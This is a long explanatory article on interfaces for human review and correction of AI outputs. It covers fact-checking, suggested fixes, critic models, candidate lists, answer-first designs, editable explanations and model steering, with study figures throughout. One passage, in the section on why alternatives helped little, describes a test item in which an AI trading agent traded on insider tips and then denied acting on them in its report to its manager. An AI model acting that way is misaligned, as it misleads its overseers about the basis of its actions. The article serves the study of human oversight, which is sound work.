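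Fact-checking can be even slower. When the Google DeepMind researchers repeated the condition with search results and quotations, raters judged 14.8 sentences per paid hour, or about one every four minutes. At that speed, checking a 20-sentence answer would take about 80 minutes, and few people would do that for an everyday question.

Sending only some of the output to people reduces the time needed for review. Rating each of the 1,918 sentences once would take about 130 hours at that speed, compared with 19 hours for the 280 on which the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. Accepting the AI's verdict on the rest and using the majority vote of raters with quotations on the 280 gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%. The same arrangement with unaided raters gave 89.3%. Practice may explain part of the difference, because the raters with quotations could have taken part in earlier rounds. The researchers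 also chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences on which they measured accuracy, so the result might be somewhat worse on new ones.

The reported accuracy figures imply that about 125 of the roughly 167 remaining mistakes were among the sentences that no person reviewed. Giving the raters better evidence would not have corrected any of those. Checking a random sample of the confident verdicts would at least show how often they are wrong.

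## Making the correction: direct edits, suggested fixes and alternatives

When the translator doubts *volume dell'ictus*, the editing program can let them type over the phrase, accept or reject a suggested replacement, or ask the model to translate the sentence again. The program could also list several candidate terms, or leave the term blank and translate the rest.

| Way of correcting | Effort | Precision | Typical failure |
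|---|---|---|---|
| Edit in place | Low for a known word, high for long changes | Changes only what the reviewer types | The reviewer lacks the right content or the time |
| Accept or reject a proposed fix | One click for a good fix, much more for a doubtful one | Changes only the marked passage | Errors without a suggestion stay in the text |
| Ask the model to redo it | A short request, then a full reread | Can change parts that were right | New errors, or one attempt after another |
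| Choose among alternatives | Reading and comparing every candidate | Depends on what is on the list | The reviewer picks a convincing wrong candidate |
| Fill in a part left open | Little typing, but some knowledge | Changes only the gap | The error is in a part the software has already filled in |

The comparison is rough because the evidence comes from very different tasks.

### Editing in place

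Typing over the output gives the reviewer the most control. Microsoft's *Pattern 9B*, part of its guidelines for AI products, recommends letting people edit every part of the output. One way is to let them edit it as they would their own text. The other is to add controls for correcting the AI, such as the radiologist's drawing tool.

It makes sense to let users correct every part of an output because designers can't foresee where an AI system will go wrong. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, contrast AI systems with an ordinary web form, which can display "Invalid email format" because its rules cover that mistake. AI errors are less predictable, so users need a way to correct or override them.

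Microsoft also lists common faults in correction controls. People may not realise they can correct the system, or may not see how. A correction may come into effect too late or take too much effort to make. In some situations, such as driving, correcting the system can be inefficient, disruptive or dangerous.

Live captioning shows how demanding direct editing can be when new text keeps appearing while people correct it. In *Communication Access Real-Time Translation Through Collaborative Correction of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Kuhn, Kersken and Zimmermann (2025) had 60 people, in groups of three, correct a computer-generated transcript in a shared document while a ten-minute German science video was playing. The software added the words in time with the speech. Another 15 people only watched the video, without captions.

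| | Correcting the transcript | Only watching |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load, 0–100 | 44.4 | 13.4 |
| Content questions answered correctly | 4 | 5.5 |

The load score is the unweighted average of the six NASA-TLX ratings. In their comments, 33 of the 60 editors wrote that they couldn't follow the content at all, and 22 said they had listened and read for errors instead of meaning. Fifteen mentioned trouble catching up with the video after making a correction.

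The editing lowered the transcript's word error rate from 9.3% to 6.2%, a net reduction of about 43 errors in a text of 1,381 words, or 14 per editor. Deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers in the same project found captions with about 5% errors significantly easier to understand than captions with about 9.5%, so a reduction of this size could matter to them. Other ways of dividing the work, such as playing the sound to some editors 10 or 20 seconds late, made no significant difference.

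The gap in load overstates how much load the corrections added, because the people who only watched had no text to read and no errors to look for. A third group that read the captions without editing them would have shown how much of the load came from correcting. An organisation that asks someone to correct live captions should still assume that they will miss part of the talk. A student who corrects the captions of a lecture, for example, may need the recording afterwards.

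### Accepting or rejecting a proposed fix

A proposed fix saves typing and may also supply something the reviewer doesn't know. *Automatic Correction of Human Translations* (Lin, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) tested such fixes on German translations of a sportswear company's marketing texts. People had written the translations, but reviewing them was the same job as reviewing machine output. Nine professional translators each reviewed 74 sentences, and the software had a suggestion for 57 of them. For a random half of the sentences, the translators saw the suggestion, if there was one, and had to accept or reject it before making other changes.

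The translators accepted 79% of the suggestions. They typed significantly less when they saw suggestions, and a tenth translator ranked the resulting sentences significantly higher. However, the suggestions didn't save time. The median review times, scaled to a 100-character sentence, were as follows.

| Suggestion | Median review time |
|---|---|
| Hidden | 36 seconds |
| Shown | 37 seconds |
| Shown and accepted | 33 seconds |
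| Shown and declined | 84 seconds |

An accepted suggestion was associated with a median saving of about 3 seconds, and a declined one with a median loss of about 48. If these medians were averages and the suggestions caused the whole difference, translators would have to accept about 94% of suggestions for the time saved to equal the time lost. The true threshold may be lower, because translators may have declined more suggestions in sentences that were difficult anyway.

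Five of the nine translators commented on reliability. One had seen several incorrect suggestions and so took longer to consider each new one, and also had to reread the whole sentence for errors the software had missed. The rereading was justified, because on the full test set for this company, the software made only 9% of the corrections a professional reviewer had made. Even if every suggestion had been correct, the translator would still have had to find most of the errors.

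On the same test set, 57% of the software's changes matched the professional's, while the translators accepted 79%. Some of the accepted changes that didn't match may have been improvements the professional hadn't thought necessary. Others may have been wrong, or matters of taste that the translators accepted because that was easier than disputing them. The study doesn't separate these cases.

Three translators thought that suggestions could save them research into a client's preferences. German, for instance, leaves some choice over hyphens, so a translator new to a client has to look up the house style or guess. In such cases, a suggestion can partly replace a glossary. For *volume dell'ictus*, the program could propose *gittata sistolica* and attach the glossary entry.

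### Critics that comment on the output

A critic model suggests what is wrong and leaves most of the repair to someone else. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes an early example, CriticGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-4 to help the people who grade ChatGPT's answers. CriticGPT quotes part of an answer and attaches a comment. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only inside a folder called "/safedir", and it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a folder with a similar name would pass the check, and recommended a safer function.

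To test the critic, the researchers paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors did, although those contractors had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, graders preferred the model's reviews to human ones in 63% of comparisons.

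CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. A longer list of complaints is more likely to include both a real bug and a false one. McAleese and colleagues could make CriticGPT list more or fewer problems, but they didn't know which setting would be best for the graders.

Some contractors started from a review written by the critic. They often kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often edited a comment or added one of their own. Their reviews were more thorough than those of contractors working alone, and contained fewer invented bugs than the critic's own reviews but more than the unaided ones. People therefore helped somewhat by removing false complaints, but they added little that the critic had missed.

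The model is long out of date, and newer critics presumably miss less. Designers can still expect people to keep or delete what is on the screen more readily than they add to it. An empty line at the end of the list, with a question such as "What else is wrong?", might prompt a few more additions, but the researchers didn't test that.

### Asking the model to redo the work

A request for a new version is quick to write, but the new version may change parts that were right. Lin and colleagues' test set gives an idea of the risk, because they used it to compare their correction software with a system that translated every sentence without using the existing German translation.

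| | Correction software | Fresh translation |
|---|---|---|
| Professional's corrections that the software also made | 9% | 31% |
| Software's changes that matched the professional's | 57% | 3% |
| Sentences without errors that it left unchanged | 97% | 40% |

The fresh translation fixed more errors, but it made about 30 changes for every one the professional had thought necessary. Many of the extra changes were probably harmless rewordings, but the reviewer would still have had to read them to find out.

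Both systems were small by today's standards. A current model given the old sentence and asked to change one term would probably leave much more of the sentence unchanged, and showing the differences between the two versions would help the translator check this. But a translator who already knows the right term can type it in a few seconds without risking other changes. A redo makes more sense when the change affects the whole text and is easy to judge, such as switching from formal to informal address.

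Correcting an output may also take several attempts. Microsoft warns that repeatedly correcting an AI system can be more work for people than doing the task themselves, and advises designers to consider disabling a feature that needs frequent correction, or letting users turn it off. Suppose translating a passage by hand takes 12 minutes. Reading the machine's version takes 2 minutes, and each new attempt adds 4 minutes for writing the request and rereading the result. After three new attempts, the translator has spent 14 minutes, 2 more than translating by hand would have taken.

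If every attempt has the same chance *p* of being good enough, the translator needs 1/*p* attempts on average, so the expected time is 2 + 4/*p* minutes. This is less than 12 minutes only if *p* is above 40%. In practice, the chance probably falls with each failure, because a model that has misinterpreted two requests may well misinterpret the next. A program could therefore put the cursor in the text after the second failed attempt, instead of offering another "try again" button.

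### Three candidate answers, or a task in pieces

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested two ways of involving human reviewers on 3,957 questions from eight collections. One was to show several candidates instead of one suggestion, which might be safer because seeing an alternative gives a reviewer a reason to question the model's top answer. The other was to split the task and leave the doubtful pieces to a person, which might make better use of what people know. The questions included whether an AI system's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should refuse a task, which of two replies a user had preferred, and which statements about a culture were true.

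The researchers collected 35,613 judgments from 416 online raters. Three people answered each question without help, three with candidate answers and three with subtasks. Each group's verdict was its most common answer.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced up to three candidate answers, each with a short reason. The interface showed them in random order and hid the model's confidence so that raters wouldn't simply take the top one.

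Google's Gemini 3 Flash created the subtasks by dividing the question into smaller ones, and it answered each several times. Its confidence in an answer was the share of attempts that agreed. The interface filled in the high-confidence answers, which raters could edit, and left the others open. The model then either divided any unresolved questions further or combined the answers into a final response for the rater to review.

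Raters without help were right on 62.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 65.3%, but they got different ones wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have been right on 78%. The following table shows how the raters did with help.

| | Three candidates (Sonnet) | Subtasks (Gemini) |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' accuracy where the model was wrong | From 36.7% to 20.6% | From 36.2% to 21.8% |
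| Raters' accuracy where the model was right | Up 7.3 points | Up 11.5 points |
| Raters' accuracy on all questions | From 62.5% to 61.7% | From 62.5% to 64.5% |

Out of every 1,000 questions, Sonnet got about 347 wrong. Raters without help correctly answered about 127 of these, and raters with candidates about 71, or 56 fewer. Overall accuracy fell much less, because raters with candidates also correctly answered about 48 more of the questions that Sonnet got right. If the review is meant to correct the model, those 48 answers don't help, and the 56 lost corrections leave errors in place.

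Some of the losses in accuracy could be dangerous. On unsafe, detailed plans for household robots, the raters' accuracy fell from 89.7% without help to 81.2% with candidates and 84.9% with subtasks.

### Why the alternatives helped so little

The right answer was often on the screen, but raters who picked from the list seldom chose it when Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong. In cases where another candidate was right, they chose that candidate 11% of the time on the deception questions and 16% of the time on the questions about preferred replies. Random guessing would have given 50%, since both kinds of question have only two possible answers.

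The raters didn't know which candidate the model preferred, so they were most likely responding to the reasons it gave. A model can presumably give better reasons for the answer it prefers. The questions also explain part of the effect, because whatever misled the model may have misled people too. Raters without help were right on only about 37% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong.

In one case, an AI trading agent bought shares after several insider tips. In its report to the manager, it mentioned the tips but denied acting on them directly. According to the answer key, the report was not deceptive because it disclosed the tips, and all three raters without help agreed. The candidate list presented the report as an attempt to obscure the true basis of the trade, and gave "partial disclosure" as the counterargument. All three raters who saw the list called the report deceptive, though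 they were less confident on average than the raters without help.

The subtasks seldom gave raters anything to fill in. On the questions about cultures, the model had already answered 96% of the subtasks, including every subtask in 86.5% of sessions. The raters were therefore mostly checking the model's answers one at a time, and those answers could all favor the same conclusion. On one question about preferred replies, the model had answered that option B showed more empathy and was better overall. All three raters with subtasks chose B, although the original user and all three raters without help had preferred A. The raters with subtasks took 57 to 347 seconds, compared with 27 to 80 seconds for those without.

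Dividing a task can also lead people to a wrong answer when the model would have got it right. One question asked for a Danish film director whose birth year was related in a certain way to those of two other Danes. Gemini's final answer was correct, but the interface showed only the subtasks. The three raters each started from a different fact that the model had filled in, and each arrived at a different wrong director.

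A better version would leave open the pieces that the model is likely to get wrong. That is difficult because confidence only moderately predicts errors. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence is higher for the right one about 73% of the time, and Gemini's about 68%. Shi and colleagues also had software choose between the human and the AI answer, mostly based on confidence. Across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and sources, even the best rule for each combination was on average 0.3 points less accurate than relying on the better source alone.

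These comparisons are observational. The researchers ran each condition as a separate online study, and their records don't establish that participants were randomly assigned. They also lacked the money to test each method with more than one model, so a difference between candidates and subtasks could come from either the method or the model.

The models' help may also have been worse than the models' own answers, because the models answering on their own could search the web for the questions about cultures and a set of factual questions, while those helping the raters could not. On the factual questions, the raters' accuracy fell by 26.3 points when they saw candidates, and poor candidates may explain much of that. The result is a warning about unreliable lists as well as lists in general. For a medical term, a list drawn from a checked glossary might do much better than three suggestions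 from the model that made the mistake.

### Asking for the reviewer's answer first

If people drift towards the answer on screen, the interface could hide the AI's answer until they have given their own. Researchers call this a form of cognitive forcing, because it makes people think about the case before they can rely on the AI. Shi and colleagues suggest testing it in future work, citing a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos which reported that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes later research with consistent results. Physicians and laypeople deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation first, and explanations that came first had a particularly strong effect on physicians.

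The remedy failed in a randomised trial by Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The 48 participants, described in the paper as physicians, included 18 final-year medical students. Each listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system. Half saw the AI's classification before they listened. The others gave their own answer first, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

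The participants had read that the system was 96% accurate, but the researchers lowered its accuracy with every ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%. In the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture from a different recording as a further sign that something was wrong.

Participants' accuracy after seeing the AI's verdict fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering before seeing the verdict didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, participants who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the verdict first, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

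Participants' first answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks. In the last block the AI was wrong every time, so anyone who changed an answer to agree with it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that people who believed in a 96% accurate system doubted themselves when it disagreed with them. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI. Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards, without prompting, that the system had become less reliable.

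The trial was a hard test, with a rapid collapse that real systems may never show. Participants knew the patient's age group and sex and where on the body the recording was made, but they had no vital signs or other clinical information. If they doubted a first answer, they could only replay the recording. Answering first might work better where reviewers can settle a disagreement with a test or a source.

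A trial with a mostly reliable AI found little overall difference between showing clinicians the AI's analysis first and having them analyse the case first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 clinicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 that compared its analysis with theirs and commented on both. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they did their own first, compared with 75% with conventional resources only. The difference between 85% and 82% was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, however, clinicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher.

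Deference looks good when the AI is usually right, so this result doesn't contradict the research from Columbia. A designer who expects few errors may prefer to show the AI's answer first. If the errors are rare but serious, the reviewer's own answer is worth having, but the heart-sound trial suggests that the interface should do more than collect it and invite a revision. It could keep the reviewer's first answer on record and send disagreements to a colleague who hasn't seen the AI's answer.

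A hospital could also use the first answers to detect a failing system. Suppose clinicians are right about 75% of heart sound recordings and their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. They would disagree with an AI that is right 90% of the time on 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 30% of recordings, and with an AI that is always wrong on 75%. By counting disagreements, the hospital could notice the change even if no single clinician did.

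The count is informative only if the AI also answers independently. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model could see the clinician's answer when the clinician went first. In a sample of those cases, all three of the clinician's diagnoses appeared in the model's supposedly independent list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model went first. An interface that asks for the reviewer's answer first should therefore withhold that answer from the model until the model has given its own.

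## Editing the steps behind an output and reusing corrections

Replacing *volume dell'ictus* with *gittata sistolica* corrects one sentence, but the machine may make the same mistake in the next abstract. To prevent that, the translator would have to change something that produced the output. Some interfaces allow this by making the explanation editable. The reviewer can change a step that led to the output, such as the weight of a word, a feature the system recognised or a line of reasoning, and the system then recomputes the output.

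Few explanations let people edit the steps behind an output and reuse their corrections. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue that people often generate explanations and then discard them without acting on them. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 38% reported trouble fitting explanations into their work. Smith-Renner and colleagues (2020) found that explanations can also frustrate users who have no way to respond to them.

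### Changing the weight of a word

An early example is EluciDebug, an email sorter that Kulesza and colleagues presented in 2015. In their approach, which they called explanatory debugging, the system explains its decision and the user corrects the explanation. As *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) describes it, the sorter starts from how common each category of mail is, then adjusts the odds for each word in the message. The user sees how much each word contributed and can raise or lower its weight.

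Suppose work and personal mail are equally common, and a colleague writes about the budget and a baseball game. In past messages, "budget" was four times as frequent in work mail as in personal mail, and "game" was twice as frequent in personal mail as in work mail. The odds that this is a work message are 4 ÷ 2, or 2 to 1. That is a probability of 67%, so the sorter puts the message in the work folder. If the user raises the weight of "game" from 2 to 12, the odds become 4 ÷ 12, or 1 to 3. The message now has a 75% probability of being personal, so it moves to the personal folder.

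In an ordinary trainable sorter, the user could only label the message as personal and couldn't directly change which words the sorter relied on. The new weight also applies to every later message that contains "game", so the user doesn't have to repeat the correction. But if the user's company starts selling video games, the same weight could cause work messages to be sorted as personal.

Kulesza and colleagues set out eight principles for such systems. Explanations should be true to the model, include everything important and be actionable, without overwhelming people. Users should be able to undo a change easily, see its effect and learn about the system over several rounds. The system should always honour feedback, because people who feel ignored may stop giving it. Some of these principles conflict, since a complete account of a large model would overwhelm anyone. Teso and colleagues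 knew of no general method that satisfied all eight. They also report that EluciDebug helped people understand the sorter better and adapt it to their needs more quickly.

Correcting the reasons behind outputs can also remove faults that reviewers would miss if they corrected only the outputs. For example, an image classifier may give the right answers by relying on a watermark that appears on one kind of training picture, but fail on pictures without it. If an explanation highlights the watermark, a reviewer can mark it as irrelevant, and some methods then retrain the model with a penalty for relying on it.

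### Correcting a feature of a bird

EluciDebug could show its real weights because its model was so simple. In a large neural network, no single weight stands for "game", so designers have to build in something that people can recognise and change. A concept bottleneck model uses named features for this. One part of the model scores each feature in a picture from 0 (absent) to 1 (present), and another part computes the label from those scores alone. The reviewer can overwrite a score, and the model recomputes the label.

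A model might classify a photograph of a blackbird in poor light by multiplying each feature's score by a weight and adding up the results for each kind of bird.

| Feature | Model's score | Weight for blackbird | Weight for crow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black feathers | 0.95 | 1 | 1 |
| Yellow beak | 0.10 | 3 | 0 |
| Heavy beak | 0.40 | 0 | 2 |

The blackbird gets 0.95 + 3 × 0.10 = 1.25 and the crow gets 0.95 + 2 × 0.40 = 1.75, so the model's label is "crow". The reviewer sees that the beak is yellow and changes that score from 0.10 to 1. The blackbird's total rises to 3.95 and the label changes to "blackbird".

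The correction works only because the model gives a yellow beak a lot of weight. If that weight were 0.5, correcting the feature would raise the blackbird's total from 1.00 to 1.45, and the label would still be "crow".

### Dermatologists and card players with sliders

In the 2020 study that introduced these models, a program replaced wrong feature scores with the true ones, and the labels became more accurate. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when people make the changes. Twelve doctors with expertise in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures of skin, with a slider for each of 22 features such as "plaque" and "scale". In a second study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with a model that read the cards and recommended moves, and half of them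 had sliders.

Seven of the 12 doctors used the sliders, making 93 changes, only 14 of which altered the model's diagnosis. On the pictures where doctors changed something, their own diagnosis matched the model's original and final labels equally often, 66% of the time, so the changes did not, on balance, bring the model's labels closer to the doctors' diagnoses. Doctors who used the sliders were right 78.6% of the time, compared with 78.0% for those who didn't.

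In the blackjack study, 23 of the 52 people with sliders used them, and 29 of their 243 changes altered the recommended move. About two-thirds of the changes seemed to be experiments, in which players moved a slider several times or left it in the middle. Among players with sliders, those who used them were not significantly more accurate than those who didn't.

In both studies, people made fewer changes as they went on, except that blackjack players kept making about two changes whenever the model had misread the cards. A designer would want roughly this pattern, in which people experiment less but keep correcting errors. Furby and colleagues acknowledge, however, that some of the decline may come from the novelty wearing off.

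People's corrections usually made the features more accurate, but mostly did not improve the accuracy of the labels computed from them. Furby and colleagues conclude that the models weighed the features differently from people, as in the version of the bird example where the beak had little effect on the label. Label accuracy held steady or improved, however, with a deliberately weakened blackjack model, which misread some cards and so gave players real mistakes to correct.

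Much of the benefit may come from just seeing the features. Blackjack players who saw them without sliders were more accurate than players who saw only the recommended move, though the difference was barely significant. Sliders may help more when users know the features best. The paper cites a document recommender in which people edited a profile of their own interests, and the recommendations became 20–47% more accurate.

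### Rewriting the model's rules

A reviewer who disagrees with how a model weighs its features needs to change the rule that combines them. *Editable XAI* (Chen, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes CoExplain, a system that allows this. It approximates a small neural network with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as whether a house's living area exceeds a certain threshold. The user can add, remove or change questions, and the system turns the edited tree back into a network. On request, it also adjusts the thresholds or rearranges the tree to fit the data better.

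In the experiment, 43 people worked on models that predicted income, house prices and heart disease. The researchers split each dataset into two parts with different patterns, trained the model on one part, and gave participants a guideline rule drawn from the other. The participants' knowledge therefore conflicted with the patterns in the model. A hospital faces a similar problem when its patients differ from those in the training data. One group could only read the decision tree, another edited it by hand, and the third also had the AI's help.

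| | Read only | Edited by hand | Edited with AI help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average editing time | – | 7.18 minutes | 3.36 minutes |
| Average number of edits | – | 14 | 9 |
| Accuracy on the guideline data | 49.5% | 71.4% | 75.7% |
| Accuracy on the model's original data | 78.9% | 59.8% | 69.9% |

With AI help, editing took about half as long. Corrections can also reduce accuracy on other cases. Editing by hand raised accuracy by 22 points on the guideline data but lowered it by 19 on the original data. With AI help, the gain was 26 points and the loss was 9. Whether the edited model is better therefore depends on which kind of case it will be used for. The gain also varied a lot between the three tasks, and the overall effect of the interface on guideline accuracy was not statistically significant. Participants started with the guideline rule, so they didn't have to work out the right content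 themselves.

Participants accepted 90% of the AI's suggested edits. Some learned from the suggestions, but others may have given in. One participant wanted to keep age in the house-price rule but followed the AI after it kept removing age. Another objected that the AI had dropped the number of bedrooms and bathrooms. The interface lists every change the AI makes and lets users set how closely the new tree must resemble their own, so people can refuse a rearrangement and still get help with the numbers.

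Editing an explanation is only useful if the explanation reflects how the model works. The trees gave the same predictions as the networks in about 97% of cases. In the rest, a user would be correcting a rule that the network hadn't followed. The match was this close partly because the trees had at most four levels and the networks were small. A readable tree would probably match a large model much less closely.

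### Felt control over a chain of reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reviewer can edit text instead of weights or rules. *Interactive Reasoning* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes Hippo, which arranges this text as a tree of topics. The user can add, rewrite or delete any part of the tree, and the model then writes its answer from the edited version. When the reasoning depends on something only the user knows, such as a budget, Hippo pauses to ask about it.

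Sixteen people used Hippo for one personal dilemma and an ordinary text display for another. One dilemma was whether to take over the finances of ageing parents who resent help. Both displays let people edit the reasoning, so any difference came from how Hippo presented it. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their control at 5.75 with Hippo and 4.19 with the text display. With Hippo, they also felt more aware of the assumptions in the reasoning and more confident about their decision, but they were not significantly more satisfied with the answers.

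Dilemmas like these have no correct answers to check against, so the study measured how people felt, not whether their edits improved anything. Participants seldom edited the reasoning unprompted. One said they knew they could edit the text display but didn't know where to start. But all 16 responded when Hippo prompted them with a question. Asking about a doubtful assumption may therefore lead to more corrections than a permanent edit button, if the questions are few. One participant took the many requests for confirmation as a sign that the model wasn't very good.

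In *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Schröppel (2026) measured the feelings and performance of eighty people who checked AI solutions to four mathematics problems. Two of the solutions were wrong. One group saw solutions divided into self-contained steps, with links between steps that depended on each other. If they commented on a faulty step, the model kept the earlier steps and rewrote the rest. The other group saw ordinary written solutions.

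| | Linked steps | Ordinary solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ease of use, 1–7 | 6.1 | 5.7 |
| Usefulness, 1–7 | 5.8 | 5.4 |
| Solutions judged correctly | 62% | 68% |
| Wrong solutions put right after feedback | 36% | 60% |

Of the differences in ratings and performance, only those in ratings were statistically significant. The last row is especially uncertain because it covers only people who had recognised at least one wrong solution, which was 13 of the 37 with linked steps and 24 of the 43 with ordinary solutions. Most people with linked steps therefore never got to use the correction feature on a real error. The linked solutions were also about three times as long as the ordinary ones, which may have cancelled out the advantage of the layout.

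### Accuracy when the correction is good

In *Deep Interaction*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what a model does with a good correction. When a user points out a mistake in ordinary dialogue, the model may apologise and then repeat it. With Deep Interaction, the user edits the model's reasoning, and a program compares the edited version with the original. The program shortens the part before the edit, emphasises the edited part and removes most of what came after, because those steps may depend on the mistake. It also masks the numbers in the text it keeps, so the model is less likely to copy its old calculation. A language model turns the result into a new prompt, and the original model tries the problem again.

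The researchers tested the model on 20,000 hard questions in mathematics and science, and it answered 54.15% correctly on the first attempt. After up to one round of correction, it had answered 65.18% correctly with dialogue and 74.89% with edited reasoning. One round of dialogue therefore corrected about 24% of the wrong answers, and one round of editing corrected about 45%. The gap was smaller after four rounds, when the model had answered 80.35% of all questions correctly with dialogue and 86.69% with editing.

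A program with access to the worked solutions made most of these corrections, so the figures measure how well the model used accurate guidance but not how well a reviewer can find the mistake. On 200 of the hardest problems, students from leading universities solved 172 within four rounds and the program solved 150, so skilled people can achieve similar results. But the students already knew that the model's first answer was wrong, which a reviewer usually doesn't. Zhou and colleagues also warn that the model may follow a user's mistaken edit and produce reasons to support it.

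A model's written reasoning may not be what produced its answer. Zhou and colleagues found that models sometimes reach the right answer through wrong steps, or repeat an old answer after the numbers in the question have changed. An interface that lets people edit reasoning should therefore show whether the answer changed after an edit. If it didn't, the reviewer may have corrected a step that had little to do with the answer.

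### Steering components inside the model

Some researchers try to avoid this problem by letting people adjust the model's internal activity. *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that does this for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with descriptions. A second network breaks CLIP's activity into components, many of which respond to something recognisable, such as women or written words. The interface ranks the components by how much they contributed to a prediction and shows example pictures for each. A slider can switch a component off, leave it unchanged or double its activity.

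Eight machine-learning researchers and engineers used the sliders to try to correct two known faults. In one, words written on a picture overrode what the picture showed. In the other, CLIP predicted a lower-status job when a woman replaced a man in the picture. All eight corrected both faults, mostly by turning down a suspicious component. One participant corrected the first fault on the fourth attempt without recognising that the writing was the problem or knowing which component responded to it.

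That participant's success shows that a control with immediate feedback can work well, but a correct output proves little. The interface displayed the true label beside each picture, so participants could keep moving sliders until the prediction matched. A reviewer who already knows the right label could type it instead. Steering is more useful than typing only if the change also corrects other pictures, which the study didn't test. Three participants worried that a change might not correct other pictures, and three worried that changing one component would disturb others. One proposed a score for the effect on the whole model, so that users could decide whether a local fix was worth making.

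In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) did count the disturbances, in a test of two small language models without any users. The models read 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. One model, Qwen 2.5 7B, detected only 65 of the hazards. But a simple classifier applied to that model's internal activity scored a hazardous case higher than a harmless one in about 98% of pairs, so the information was present inside the model but often didn't affect the answer.

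The researchers tried four ways of changing the models' internal activity so that the answers would include the missed hazards. The first row below is for the other model, which has a layer of named medical concepts much like the bird features. The remaining rows are for Qwen, and each row gives the method's best result.

| What the researchers changed | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
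|---|---|---|
| Named medical concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Components linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activity at one layer, towards that of detected hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Activity along a "truthfulness" direction | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Changing random concepts corrected 26 hazards and lost 29, much the same effect as changing the relevant ones. Nearly all the concept scores in that model were close to zero, so they contributed little to its answers. For the components, the researchers suspect that later layers made up for a change in one layer. In both cases, a person with sliders would have seen sensibly named controls that did almost nothing useful. Designers could guard against this by moving each slider to both ends on a set of test cases and hiding any that leave the outputs unchanged.

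The gap between what the model contained and what it wrote is probably smaller than it looks, because the researchers counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained certain keywords. A better counting method raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%. The researchers used the same keywords with and without steering, so the undercounting affects the comparison between methods less.

Steering with the truthfulness direction recovered more hazards than it lost, but only because Qwen had missed so many by this count. If a better model missed 100 of 1,000 hazards, steering at the same rates would recover about 24 of them and lose about 55 of the other 900. At these rates, steering helps only if the model misses more than about 20% of hazards. Basu and colleagues suggest using the classifier to flag doubtful cases for a person instead, which would leave the model's correct answers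 unchanged.

### Carrying a correction over to later images

Correcting ordinary outputs can also improve later ones, without anyone adjusting the model's internal activity. Some of the clearest examples come from image segmentation, in which software outlines an organ or a cell and a person corrects the outline. The review *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) distinguishes improving the current outline from learning that helps with the next image. With the Segment Anything model, each extra click can improve the current outline but does not change the model. The BIFSeg system does change its model after a correction, but only to suit the current image.

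RootPainter3D keeps training its model on a user's corrections as they work through a series of scans. One physician used it to outline 933 hearts. The last ten took an average of 122 seconds each, including inspection, compared with 421 seconds by hand. These times come from one person and leave out pauses of 20 seconds or more. In a study of Cellpose 2.0, which outlines cells, one annotator corrected each image and retrained the model before going on to the next. The annotator drew 167 objects by hand, compared with 663 without the model's help. Part of that saving came from starting with a model that could already outline cells.

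A system can also reuse corrections without retraining. MultiverSeg keeps finished images with their outlines and uses them as examples when it outlines the next one. Similarly, an editing program could give the translation model a client's earlier corrections along with each new text. Removing a bad example is then easy, whereas undoing its effect on a retrained model may be hard. The tests of MultiverSeg used simulated corrections, so they don't show how much time people would save.

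Corrections are not always better training data than fresh labels. With the original RootPainter, two people spent equal time correcting the model's outlines and labelling images completely. On new images, measurements from the model trained on corrections agreed slightly better with the reference than those from the model trained on complete labels, but the difference was not significant.

Developers also have to decide what an uncorrected area means. The Cellpose annotator checked and completed every outline, so the model could treat the whole image as approved. RootPainter's users mark only some mistakes, so the rest of the image remains unknown. Similarly, a translator who leaves a sentence unchanged may have approved it or may not have read it carefully. A system that trains on every unchanged sentence would learn from the errors that reviewers missed. A separate mark for "checked and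 correct" would prevent some of this but require an extra click.

### Limiting what a saved correction can change

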